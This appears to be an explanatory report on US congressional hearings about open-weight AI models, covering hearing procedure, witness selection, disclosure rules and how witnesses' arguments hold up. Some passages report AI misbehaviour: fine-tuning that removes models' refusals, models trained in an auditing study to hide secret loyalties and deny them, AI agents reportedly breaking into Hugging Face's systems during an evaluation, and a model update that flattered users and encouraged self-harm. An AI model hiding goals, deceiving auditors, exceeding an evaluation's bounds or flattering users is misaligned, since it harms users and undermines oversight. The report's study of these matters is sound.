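# Congressional testimony on open-weight AI models and its effect on US legislation

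## Open-weight models and how a congressional hearing works

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since 2023, US House and Senate committees have asked company executives, academic researchers and policy analysts whether the government should promote the release of such models, restrict it or leave it alone. Each witness files a prepared statement, which the committee usually publishes later with the questions and answers. Members and their staff can draw on that record when they write bills, explain them in committee reports or press federal agencies for rules. They can also ignore it, so a statement's presence in the record is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

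### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model predicts what text should come next by turning text into numbers and combining them with billions of other numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit a huge collection of text a little better each time. The finished weights are stored in a set of files and contain nearly everything the model has learned. The software that uses them to make predictions is short by comparison.

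The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and people reach the model through an app or a paid connection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that because every request passes through the company, it can watch how people use the model, update its safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model can use it without connecting to the developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, that person can study, modify and share the model, and run it on a private computer or a rented cloud account.

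When people run a model privately, its developer can't see how they use it. Researchers can study the model's internal numbers as well as its answers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with letting independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best available. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A hospital could fine-tune a model on medical text, but someone else can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to stop them refusing such requests. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, since the user can choose not to run them. Casper and colleagues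 conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most make the job tedious and expensive.

An open-weight release becomes permanent once other people have copies of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can take down its own copy and a hosting site can delist a model. Either step makes the model harder to find but does not remove the copies on other people's disks. A law meant to keep weights out of circulation therefore has to apply before publication.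 A law that applies later can reach the companies that host, sell or use the copies, but it will miss many of them.

Witnesses use the term marginal risk for the harm that publishing a model adds to what closed models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that work with dangerous biology requires. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The release probably added less risk than that score alone would suggest, because R1 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models, did about as well on the same test, and a person who wanted that help could already have downloaded one of them. The same paper repeats an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight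 models trail frontier models, the most capable at a given time, by six months to a year.

Abilities can also spread without published weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of what it can do. Distillation requires access to the outputs but not the weights, so closed models are exposed to it too.

Inconsistent use of the word "open" confuses this debate. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats openness as a range. At one end are fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and weights. At the other are open-weight models, whose developers may release only the weights. An outsider can run and alter an open-weight model but usually cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*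 (2026) uses the distinction in its title to call for more openness. In hearings, members and witnesses call nearly everything with downloadable weights "open source", and sometimes they use terms even more loosely. In the printed record of a May 2025 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell praises "an OpenAI approach", by which she meant an open architecture that would beat a closed Chinese one. The company's name may be a transcription error, and OpenAI had at that point released no open-weight model since 2019.

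### From invitation to printed volume

The committee's chair sets the subject of a hearing, and the chair's staff invite most of the witnesses. In both chambers, the minority party's members on the committee may call their own witnesses for at least one day if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. Both chambers also require a week's public notice, which a committee can shorten for good cause.

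The witness then writes the prepared statement. House Rule XI, clause 2(g)(5), directs committees to require written statements in advance "to the greatest extent practicable" and to limit witnesses' oral presentations to brief summaries. It sets no deadline, so committees set their own. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) call for the text two working days ahead. The Senate's equivalent, Rule XXVI, paragraph 4, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires a statement at least one day before the appearance, unless the chair and the senior minority member agree to waive this. It exempts the Appropriations Committee. Individual committees can be stricter, and the Senate HELP Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require 48 hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026),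 Senate deadlines usually fall between 24 and 72 hours before the hearing, and committees seldom limit a statement's length. Staff may summarize the statements before the hearing, so a senator may know a witness's argument only from the summary.

House witnesses who do not speak for a government must also fill in a disclosure form, under what Congress calls the Truth in Testimony rule. Clause 2(g)(5) requires three things with the statement:

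- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from a foreign government, that the witness or the organisation represented received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing, with amounts and sources;
- whether the witness is a fiduciary, for example a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

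A form that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in March 2026 has the same wording. A policy analyst whose institute takes donations from a company that publishes open models, or from one that sells closed ones, has nowhere on the form to disclose this unless the analyst also holds a position at the company. The form has no place to list shareholdings either.

Practice is looser than the rule. The Energy and Commerce form that Evans (2025) completed for a hearing unrelated to AI, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, covered money received since January 1, 2023. That is about thirty months, although the form's instructions quote the 36-month rule. The date comes from the committee's own rules, which count the current calendar year and the two before it. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reported that 89 percent of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign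 Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 worked for organisations that took foreign government money. More than half of those witnesses disclosed none of it. Some may have had a defence, because the rule covers only money related to the hearing's subject, and witnesses decide for themselves what is related.

The Senate has no counterpart to this form in Rule XXVI. Otherwise the two chambers' rules run fairly close together:

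| | House (Rule XI) | Senate (Rule XXVI) |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | In advance where practicable; each committee sets the deadline | At least one day ahead; some committees want it sooner |
| Disclosure | Federal and foreign-government money, fiduciary roles | None |
| Questions | Five minutes per member until all have had a turn | Each committee sets its own limit |
| Publication | Statement online 24 hours before the appearance if practicable, one day after it at the latest | Recording or transcript online within 21 business days |

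At the hearing, the witness summarizes the prepared statement aloud and members ask questions, often drafted by staff, usually alternating between the parties. Five minutes is not long for a subject like fine-tuning, and much of the detail comes later, in answers to questions for the record, which members send in writing after the hearing. The Energy and Commerce Committee gives its members ten business days to submit these questions and must keep the record open for at least 120 days after sending them to the witness. For the Senate Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI filed a prepared statement of about two printed pages and later gave nine senators written answers that fill about nine pages.

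Finally, the committee prints the full record, which House rules permit but do not require. The record sometimes includes letters from people who did not testify. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a typical volume. It contains oral testimony from Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face (from page 31), his prepared statement (from page 33), and seven pages of his answers to later questions (from page 100). The hearing took place on June 22, 2023, but the volume is dated 2024, so anyone who wanted to use those answers in a bill in autumn 2023 would have had to get them from the committee's staff.

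### Hearings with a bill and hearings without one

The 2023 Science Committee hearing had no bill before it. Its chairman, Frank Lucas, said it was meant to explore how Congress could support AI development in the national interest, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, hoped Congress would soon get past "the factfinding stage". People often call such sessions oversight hearings, though strictly oversight means checking how agencies carry out existing laws. Paragraph 8 of Senate Rule XXVI pairs that work with considering what new laws may be necessary, and AI hearings have mostly leaned towards considering new laws. The hearing recorded on the House Science Committee Democrats' *DeepSeek* (2025) page was about a single Chinese company.

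A legislative hearing deals with named bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *American Global Competitiveness at 250* (2026) lists ten bills for one afternoon in June 2026, on subjects from robotics to memory chips, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. A witness can say which clause is wrong and what should replace it, and a later reader can compare that advice with the next version of the bill. After a general hearing, there is no bill text to compare with the testimony, so tracing its influence is mostly guesswork. Witnesses rarely take an oath at either kind of hearing. The Congressional Research Service finds sworn testimony more common when a Senate committee is investigating something or considering a nominee.

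### Where testimony can go next

A witness's idea can appear as early as the discussion draft, which is bill text that a sponsor circulates for comment before introducing it. On the June 2026 agenda, four bills had numbers and six, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, had none because nobody had introduced them yet. Once a member introduces a bill, the House generally refers it to a committee. The bill may stay there, since a committee need not act on a measure, according to the House's manual of procedure.

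If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members offer amendments and vote. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the House requirements. The markup can start no earlier than the third day on which members have notice, the committee must make the text public 24 hours ahead, and a majority of the committee must be present to send the bill to the full House. The Senate has the same majority requirement. A committee report usually accompanies the bill. It explains the bill's purpose and can cite testimony, and House members who disagree can attach their own views.

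Federal agencies can also write binding rules, either because a statute orders them to or under powers they already have, usually after taking public comment. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, an export control covering advanced chips and some model weights, came from an agency and never went through a markup. Senators still argued over it in hearings. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told the May 2025 hearing that he had opposed the rule for months and that President Trump planned to rescind it.

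Members of Congress often announce legislation at these hearings before the witnesses testify. In the same opening remarks, Cruz announced a forthcoming bill to create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI. Seven weeks later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi used an opening statement to announce the No Adversarial AI Act, which he and the chairman were introducing that day (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. Earlier witnesses may have shaped either proposal, but the witnesses waiting to testify had no part in the announcement.

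### Main hearings, 2023 to 2026

Members or witnesses discussed open models, or the Chinese companies that publish them, at each of these:

- **June 22, 2023:** House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, on AI and the national interest.
- **July 25, 2023:** Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on principles for regulating AI.
- **September 19, 2023:** Senate Intelligence Committee, on AI and national security.
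- **September 17, 2024:** Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on the views of AI company insiders.
- **April 8, 2025:** House Science subcommittee on research and technology, on DeepSeek.
- **May 8, 2025:** Senate Commerce Committee, on computing and innovation.
- **June 25, 2025:** House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, on AI rivalry with China.
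- **June 30, 2026:** House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, on ten technology bills.

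## Who is invited to testify

Witnesses can testify before a congressional committee only by invitation, and the chair makes the final decision on whom to invite. Committees need outside witnesses because, as Ban, Park and You (2025) point out in *How Congress Gathers Information*, members legislate on subjects from climate change to agriculture without being experts in them. A chair who wants expertise on open-weight models can invite a Meta scientist, a think-tank analyst or a former OpenAI employee, and the choice affects what testimony goes on the record.

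### How the two parties fill a panel

Committee staff look for potential witnesses and often interview them, and the chair usually sends the formal letter of invitation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Staff sometimes meet witnesses again before the hearing to answer questions and go over procedure. Senate committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite people from one side only. The Senate Finance Committee is unusual in letting every member choose witnesses.

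The minority party's right to a day of its own witnesses is useful mostly as a threat. In the House, where the right dates from 1971, minority members have seldom used it, because the majority usually negotiates with them and invites people they ask for. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a "backstop". The right is also limited, because the chair picks the day and the place, the majority can add a further day with more witnesses of its own, and the committee need not allow testimony outside the announced subject. If that subject is Chinese theft of American AI, for example, the committee could refuse to hear a minority witness discuss the market power of American AI companies.

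Some House committees' rules let the minority treat its right to call witnesses as satisfied once the chair has allowed it one. A House AI hearing in September 2025 had one, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who is labeled "Minority Witness" in the printed House record. The other two witnesses were the president of the Consumer Technology Association and the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation. Many witness lists have no such label, so readers have to guess which party invited each witness.

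A chair who already has a proposal wants witnesses who will support it. When Senator Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee met in September 2024, he and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had already drafted a framework that would license companies doing high-risk AI development. Two of the four witnesses, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, praised it in their opening remarks. Blumenthal said he hoped the hearing would give his colleagues a sense of urgency. Hawley said former insiders were worth hearing because company executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying" (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

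The minority wants at least one witness who will dispute the majority's case. In a guide to hearings written when their party was in the minority, the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) suggest quoting one witness's written statement to another and asking for a reaction. This works only if the panel includes witnesses who disagree. Both parties also want press coverage, and the Congressional Research Service notes that committees may invite celebrity witnesses to attract it.

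Most people accept an invitation because a hearing publicizes their views, but they can refuse. According to Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing's central example was an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Chris Painter, president of the outside evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. Because Altman was absent, senators could not question him in public about those figures. A Senate committee or subcommittee can subpoena someone who refuses, though subpoenas are most common in investigations.

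### Thirty witnesses at eight hearings

The table groups witnesses at eight hearings by employer. The hearings were chosen for their relevance to open models, so the counts apply only to these panels. "AI company" means a company that builds or distributes AI models. University research centers count as universities, and witnesses with two posts are counted under the one listed first in the witness list or their statement.

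| Hearing | AI company | Other company or trade group | University | Think tank or non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2023, House Science | 1: Hugging Face | 1: Lux Capital | 2: Harvard, Georgetown | 1: RAND |
| July 25, 2023, Senate Judiciary | 1: Anthropic | 0 | 2: Berkeley, Montréal | 0 |
| Sept. 19, 2023, Senate Intelligence | 1: Meta | 0 | 1: George Washington | 1: CSIS |
| Sept. 17, 2024, Senate Judiciary | 1: Hugging Face | 0 | 1: Georgetown | 1: California Initiative for Technology and Democracy |
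| May 8, 2025, Senate Commerce | 2: OpenAI, Microsoft | 2: AMD, CoreWeave | 0 | 0 |
| April 16, 2026, House China committee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3: Brookings, Silverado, America First Policy Institute |
| June 4, 2026, House Homeland Security | 1: Google | 2: Corridor, Frontier Model Forum | 0 | 1: Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| June 30, 2026, House Energy and Commerce | 0 | 2: Boston Dynamics, Chamber of Commerce | 0 | 2: Abundance Institute, Federation of American Scientists |
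| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **6** | **9** |

The columns add up to 29 because they leave out the thirtieth witness, Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI seven months before the hearing and testified as a former employee.

This report counts the Frontier Model Forum as a trade group because its members are companies, though it could also be classed as a nonprofit. Its director, Chris Meserole, described it to the Homeland Security subcommittee as an "industry supported nonprofit" with six member firms: Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said he had not come to advocate particular policies, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Google also had its own witness at the hearing.

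All six university witnesses appeared in 2023 and 2024. Two of them, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, made up most of the panel in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). None of the 15 witnesses in 2025 and 2026 came from a university. The sample can't establish that committees lost interest in academics, because the earlier and later hearings also differed in party and chamber. Democrats chaired three of the four earlier hearings, while Republicans chaired all four later ones, most of which were in the House. Including Hawley's September 2026 hearing would also have changed the result, because Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified there.

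The hearings left out some obvious witnesses. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* (2026) had three think-tank analysts, whom members could ask what American AI companies had lost, but no one from those companies. The four witnesses at the May 2025 hearing were all executives with a commercial stake: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. No one at any of the eight hearings testified for a hospital or a school that might run an open model on its own computers. Such users entered the record through other witnesses, as when Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the House Science Committee that 15,000 organizations were building AI features on the company's platform.

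Letters to the committee can supply some of the views missing from the witness list, but their writers don't face questions. Any count of the arguments made in testimony, such as the one in a thematic study of the 2023–2024 Senate hearings, partly reflects who was invited.

### How these panels compare with Congress as a whole

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types of employer or affiliation by matching them to lists of more than a million organization names, then cleaned up the matches by hand. About 3 percent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

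Federal officials were the largest group of witnesses, at 25 percent. Corporations and trade associations together supplied 15 percent, universities and think tanks 8.5 percent, and other non-profits 7.5 percent. On the open-model panels, by contrast, companies and trade groups supplied 14 of the 30 witnesses, and nobody testified on behalf of a federal agency. Some of the difference must come from the choice of hearings, since a budget hearing with agency heads would not have made the list. Still, on these eight days members questioned the companies and their critics without hearing from the officials who would have to enforce any law.

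Congress also hears fewer witnesses than it used to. The number of House witnesses peaked at 29,665 in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and by the end of the dataset Congress as a whole was hearing about a fifth as many people as at the peak. Ban and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a 1995 cut in the number of subcommittees, stronger party leaders and the time members spend raising money.

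Ban and colleagues' main finding on witness selection is that committees invite officials, think tanks and universities at higher rates when no bill is before them, and turn more to trade associations, labor unions and membership groups when there is one. Their explanation is that a chair without a bill is free to use the hearing to learn, while a chair with a bill needs to know who will support it and wants to build a case for it. The June 30, 2026 hearing on ten bills fits this pattern, since the panel included the Chamber of Commerce and no university, but a single hearing is weak evidence.

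The choice of witnesses matters because different witnesses bring different information. Ban and colleagues searched House transcripts from ten Congresses for words associated with analysis. These words made up the largest share of testimony from officials and researchers, and the smallest share from private citizens and religious groups. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use about 32 more of them than a private citizen. The measure is crude because it only picks up vocabulary, so a witness who confidently made a wrong claim about fine-tuning could still score well.

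Committees also invite fewer officials and more people from think tanks and universities when the president is not from the committee's majority party. We would therefore expect more officials in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers, but the open-model panels in those years had none. That sample is too small and selective to be strong evidence against a pattern found in such a large dataset.

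Congress also lost an in-house source of technical advice when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared committees that had relied heavily on information produced inside Congress with those that had not, before and after the closure. The committees that had relied heavily on it invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterwards. In-house experts had probably helped staff work out whom to call.

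Maher, Seguin and colleagues (2020), in *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, looked only at anthropologists, economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists, whom they identified from 879,960 appearances at 91,809 hearings. They searched for job titles, the names of well-known scholars, and the staff of 205 think tanks and six government bodies, then had student coders check the results. The checks were needed because more than half of the matches for well-known scholars were false. For example, a search for the sociologist William Julius Wilson also found 11 other William Wilsons.

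Maher and colleagues found 15,506 appearances by social scientists, or 1.8 percent of the total. Economists appeared more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. About one appearance in eight was on behalf of a think tank, and that share has grown. Jeffrey Ding, the George Washington University political scientist who testified in September 2023, would qualify for the dataset, but computer scientists such as Russell and Bengio would not. Maher and colleagues stress that their counts cannot show what influence testimony had.

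Both teams took their records from ProQuest, a commercial database, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation. Both datasets end before Congress began asking about open-weight models. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, uses witness records up to 2022, which still end a year before the first hearing in the table.

### Two jobs and one label

Sorting witnesses by employer is harder than the table makes it look, because a witness can have more than one. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), a statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, has "Chief AI Scientist, Meta" under the title, but its introduction gives his professorship at New York University before his job at Meta. Meta published open-weight models, so a senator deciding how far to trust LeCun on openness would want to know about that job first. In this case senators could easily see it, since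 the witness list in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open hearing* (2024) mentions only Meta.

Benjamin Jensen testified at the same hearing and is harder to classify. The committee lists him as a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, while Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) calls him a professor at the Marine Corps University School of Advanced Warfighting. He could count as a think-tank witness, an academic or, since the Marine Corps runs the school, a government employee. The cover page of Jensen (2023), in *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, names both employers and notes that neither takes policy positions, so the views are his own.

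Margaret Mitchell appeared on the September 2024 witness list as "Former Staff Research Scientist, Google AI". She was then working at Hugging Face, a company built around sharing open models. Blumenthal mentioned this when he introduced her and added that she was appearing in a personal capacity, but someone reading only the list would take her for a former insider with no current stake in the industry.

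Hugging Face had an even closer connection to another panel, where two of the five witnesses had an interest in its success. Its chief executive, Delangue, testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023 beside Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, the venture capital firm that had led the company's latest funding round. The chairman mentioned the investment in his introductions, and Farshchi named Hugging Face as one of his firm's companies, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

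### What the disclosure forms miss

These connections became known because a witness or a chair chose to mention them. Fourteen of the 30 witnesses testified in the Senate, which has no equivalent of the House's Truth in Testimony form. Witnesses at the September 2024 and June 4, 2026, hearings swore to tell the truth, but the oath did not require them to volunteer a donor's name.

Where the form does apply, witnesses often leave things out. POGO, a government watchdog group, reports in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* that witnesses from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disclosed no federal grants or contracts on any of their forms, while the council's annual report listed six US government offices as major donors. The omissions may have been legal if the money was unrelated to the hearings' subjects. The journalists Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues reported that expert witnesses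 with potential conflicts of interest often disclose far less than the law requires. POGO also cites CSIS as an example of how foreign donors can have an interest in US policy that the rule does not fully capture.

The House has tightened the rule before, adding the question about fiduciary roles in January 2021, and Responsible Statecraft notes that withholding information from a committee is a federal crime. But a witness can sometimes answer truthfully and reveal nothing, because someone who acts as a foreign agent without registering can honestly deny being registered. Federal prosecutors indicted a Korea specialist for allegedly acting as an unregistered agent. She had told House committees at three hearings between 2016 and 2022 that she was not a registered foreign agent.

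Think-tank witnesses need not name their corporate donors, which is a problem even though nothing here shows that a witness on open models misled a committee. House committees can ask for more than the standard form does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Natural Resources Committee asks about lawsuits involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign contracts still under negotiation. A committee planning a hearing on open models could also add a question about corporate donors.

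## The case for open release in prepared statements

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun of Meta both argued for open release in 2023, and both companies stood to gain from it. That is a good reason to check their claims, and there is now plenty of evidence to check them against, because researchers, companies and security teams have worked with published weights for three years.

### What Delangue and LeCun told Congress

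When Delangue testified to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023, some senators were already worried about open models. According to VentureBeat, they had written to Mark Zuckerberg two weeks earlier about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, citing spam, fraud and malware among the possible misuses.

In his written testimony, Delangue (2023) argued that access to models and training data lets outsiders audit a system, reduce its risks and find valuable uses for it. He wrote that a closed system can hide illegal or harmful data, and complained that a few rich organizations dominated the field. He admitted that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, and said Hugging Face dealt with this through documentation, moderation and limits on who could download some sensitive models.

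He offered two main pieces of evidence. Researchers at the University of Maryland had used OPT, an open model from Meta, to develop watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-written text that software can detect later. Stanford researchers had also scored developers on compliance with the European Union's planned AI law. BigScience, the project behind the open model BLOOM, was the only one to score above 75 percent, while several others, including Anthropic, scored below 25 percent. His own company, Hugging Face, had taken part in BigScience.

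Most of what Delangue asked for would cost public money. He wanted more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and he wanted versions of its AI risk guidance for particular kinds of system, such as language models. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers computing power, and called for detailed documentation of all models and datasets, open or closed. His prepared statement did not ask for a law protecting open release. When the chairman asked how to avoid stifling innovation, Delangue said Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, as with software, rather than the general technology.

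LeCun made a broader case to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. He argued that if more people could test a model, they would find more of its weaknesses, which an open community could then fix. He also argued that a shared model would become an industry standard, like the internet in 1992, and companies would build on it instead of each making their own. He expected the United States to improve its models faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them.

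His evidence was almost entirely historical. He said that companies such as IBM set up groups to share code in the 1950s and 1960s, and that open-source programs such as Linux now run much of the internet. He cited no research on open models and never mentioned Llama 2, the open-weight model Meta had released two months earlier. He conceded that some models should stay closed. He asked governments, especially democracies, to agree on common standards, and said Meta would welcome working with regulators on transparency requirements and on rules for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

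### Inspecting a model

The comparison with Linux fails where it matters most for safety, because a programmer who suspects a fault in Linux can read the code and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way.

Researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they could not learn through a chat interface. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed 258 papers whose methods required access to weights and found that 27 percent examined a model's internal workings. One of those papers showed that minor edits to a single layer could make a model give harmful answers about subjects as different as biotechnology and finance. This finding is useful to a hospital or bank that plans to adapt an open model.

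Weights do not show what data a model was trained on, however. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues studied, which include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, came with its original training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Companies with open models scored higher on average, but while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, about half, though the index also changed many of its questions that year.

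Delangue's evidence from Stanford does not apply to companies that publish only weights. BLOOM came with open, documented training data, which most of the popular open-weight models lack. The evidence does fit his own position, since his statement called for sharing datasets as well as models.

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor may fail to work out how a model will behave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. They then had an AI investigator examine each model with various tools and make up to ten guesses at the end.

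The investigator found the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but one tool meant to push a model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent.

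These results complicate the inspection argument, because the advantage of weights over a chat window is access to the model's internals. Part of the problem was the investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up good evidence, the investigator could overlook it or lose it among irrelevant results. Open weights also helped in less obvious ways. The most effective technique was to have the model continue raw text, which a closed service can refuse to do. And because Meta had published the original model, the team could release all 56 models for others to study.

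Biases seem especially hard to detect in models that don't state them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment with planted biases, in which auditors who could only prompt a model did much better when the model often stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). The AI auditor ran on Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to save money.

LeCun predicted that outsiders would test open models, and they have. He also expected them to find and fix the weaknesses, which looks too optimistic. The best tool in *AuditBench* still failed in about four runs out of ten, and a fix does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

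### Repeating and extending research

The research argument has held up better than any other. Besides the 27 percent of papers that examined internals, Miller and colleagues found that 67 percent fine-tuned a model and 27 percent compressed one to run on cheaper hardware (many did more than one of these). In nearly all of the 137 closed-model papers they used for comparison, researchers only prompted the model and studied its answers. The exceptions were eight papers, which the team had to search for specifically, that fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's paid API. That service accepted a training file of at most 512 megabytes and did not let researchers see what changed inside the model.

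Some of this work spread widely. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2, an open model from OpenAI, to handle long texts with less memory. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 2,000 times, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method.

These percentages describe how researchers use weights, but they don't measure how much AI research depends on weights, because Miller and colleagues picked only papers that needed them. The benefits also reached researchers outside the US, since 64 percent of the papers had authors at US organizations and 38 percent had authors at Chinese ones.

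Open weights also make it easier to repeat an experiment on the same model, because a downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. Closed models can change or be withdrawn. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decide whether numbers were prime. Performance varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

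A closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the language model, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer. It also usually doesn't show the probabilities the model assigned to other answers, which a doctor would want to know before relying on a diagnosis. For these reasons, Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for testing and comparing models, while closed models are currently inadequate for most such work.

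They are less confident that weights are enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. Explaining this often requires the training data, the training code or saved copies from earlier in training. Without the training data, even simple tests can be unreliable, because a high score may reflect memory rather than ability if the questions were in that data. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Some developers do publish their training data and code, as with the OLMo and Pythia models.

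A critic could also say that researchers need better access to closed models more than they need published weights, because the most capable models are usually closed. At Delangue's hearing, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard asked Congress to support access to models for independent research and audits, and to protect outside testers from lawsuits, according to the printed record of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. This could work for many studies without publishing the weights. Miller and colleagues agree that companies could offer much deeper access than they do, but think concerns about trade secrets and revenue discourage them. Without a legal requirement, then, researchers would depend on companies' willingness to grant access.

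### Who gets to compete

Delangue and LeCun both said openness would help more companies take part in AI. Delangue wanted many people building many kinds of model, while LeCun thought a shared standard would be better than "dozens of companies building many different AI models". Under a shared standard, fewer companies would make the underlying models and more would make products from them. The company that published the standard would be in a strong position, and Meta was an obvious candidate.

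Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, an investor in Hugging Face, was on Delangue's side at the June 2023 hearing, but he also supplied the best objection to Delangue's case. He told the committee that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. He said Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investor's own computers, and he warned of a concentration of resources like Standard Oil's. Published weights save a start-up the cost of training that particular model, but the start-up must still pay to run it and is no closer to affording the next one. Farshchi and Delangue both asked Congress to fund public computing for researchers, which suggests that neither thought open models would be enough.

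Representative Ted Lieu generally supported open source, but asked how America could lead if its competitors could "simply copy it", and how companies would make money. Delangue replied that American leadership had come from openly published research, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT. Lieu said he did not object to open research. His question was about giving away the finished product, and Delangue never really answered it.

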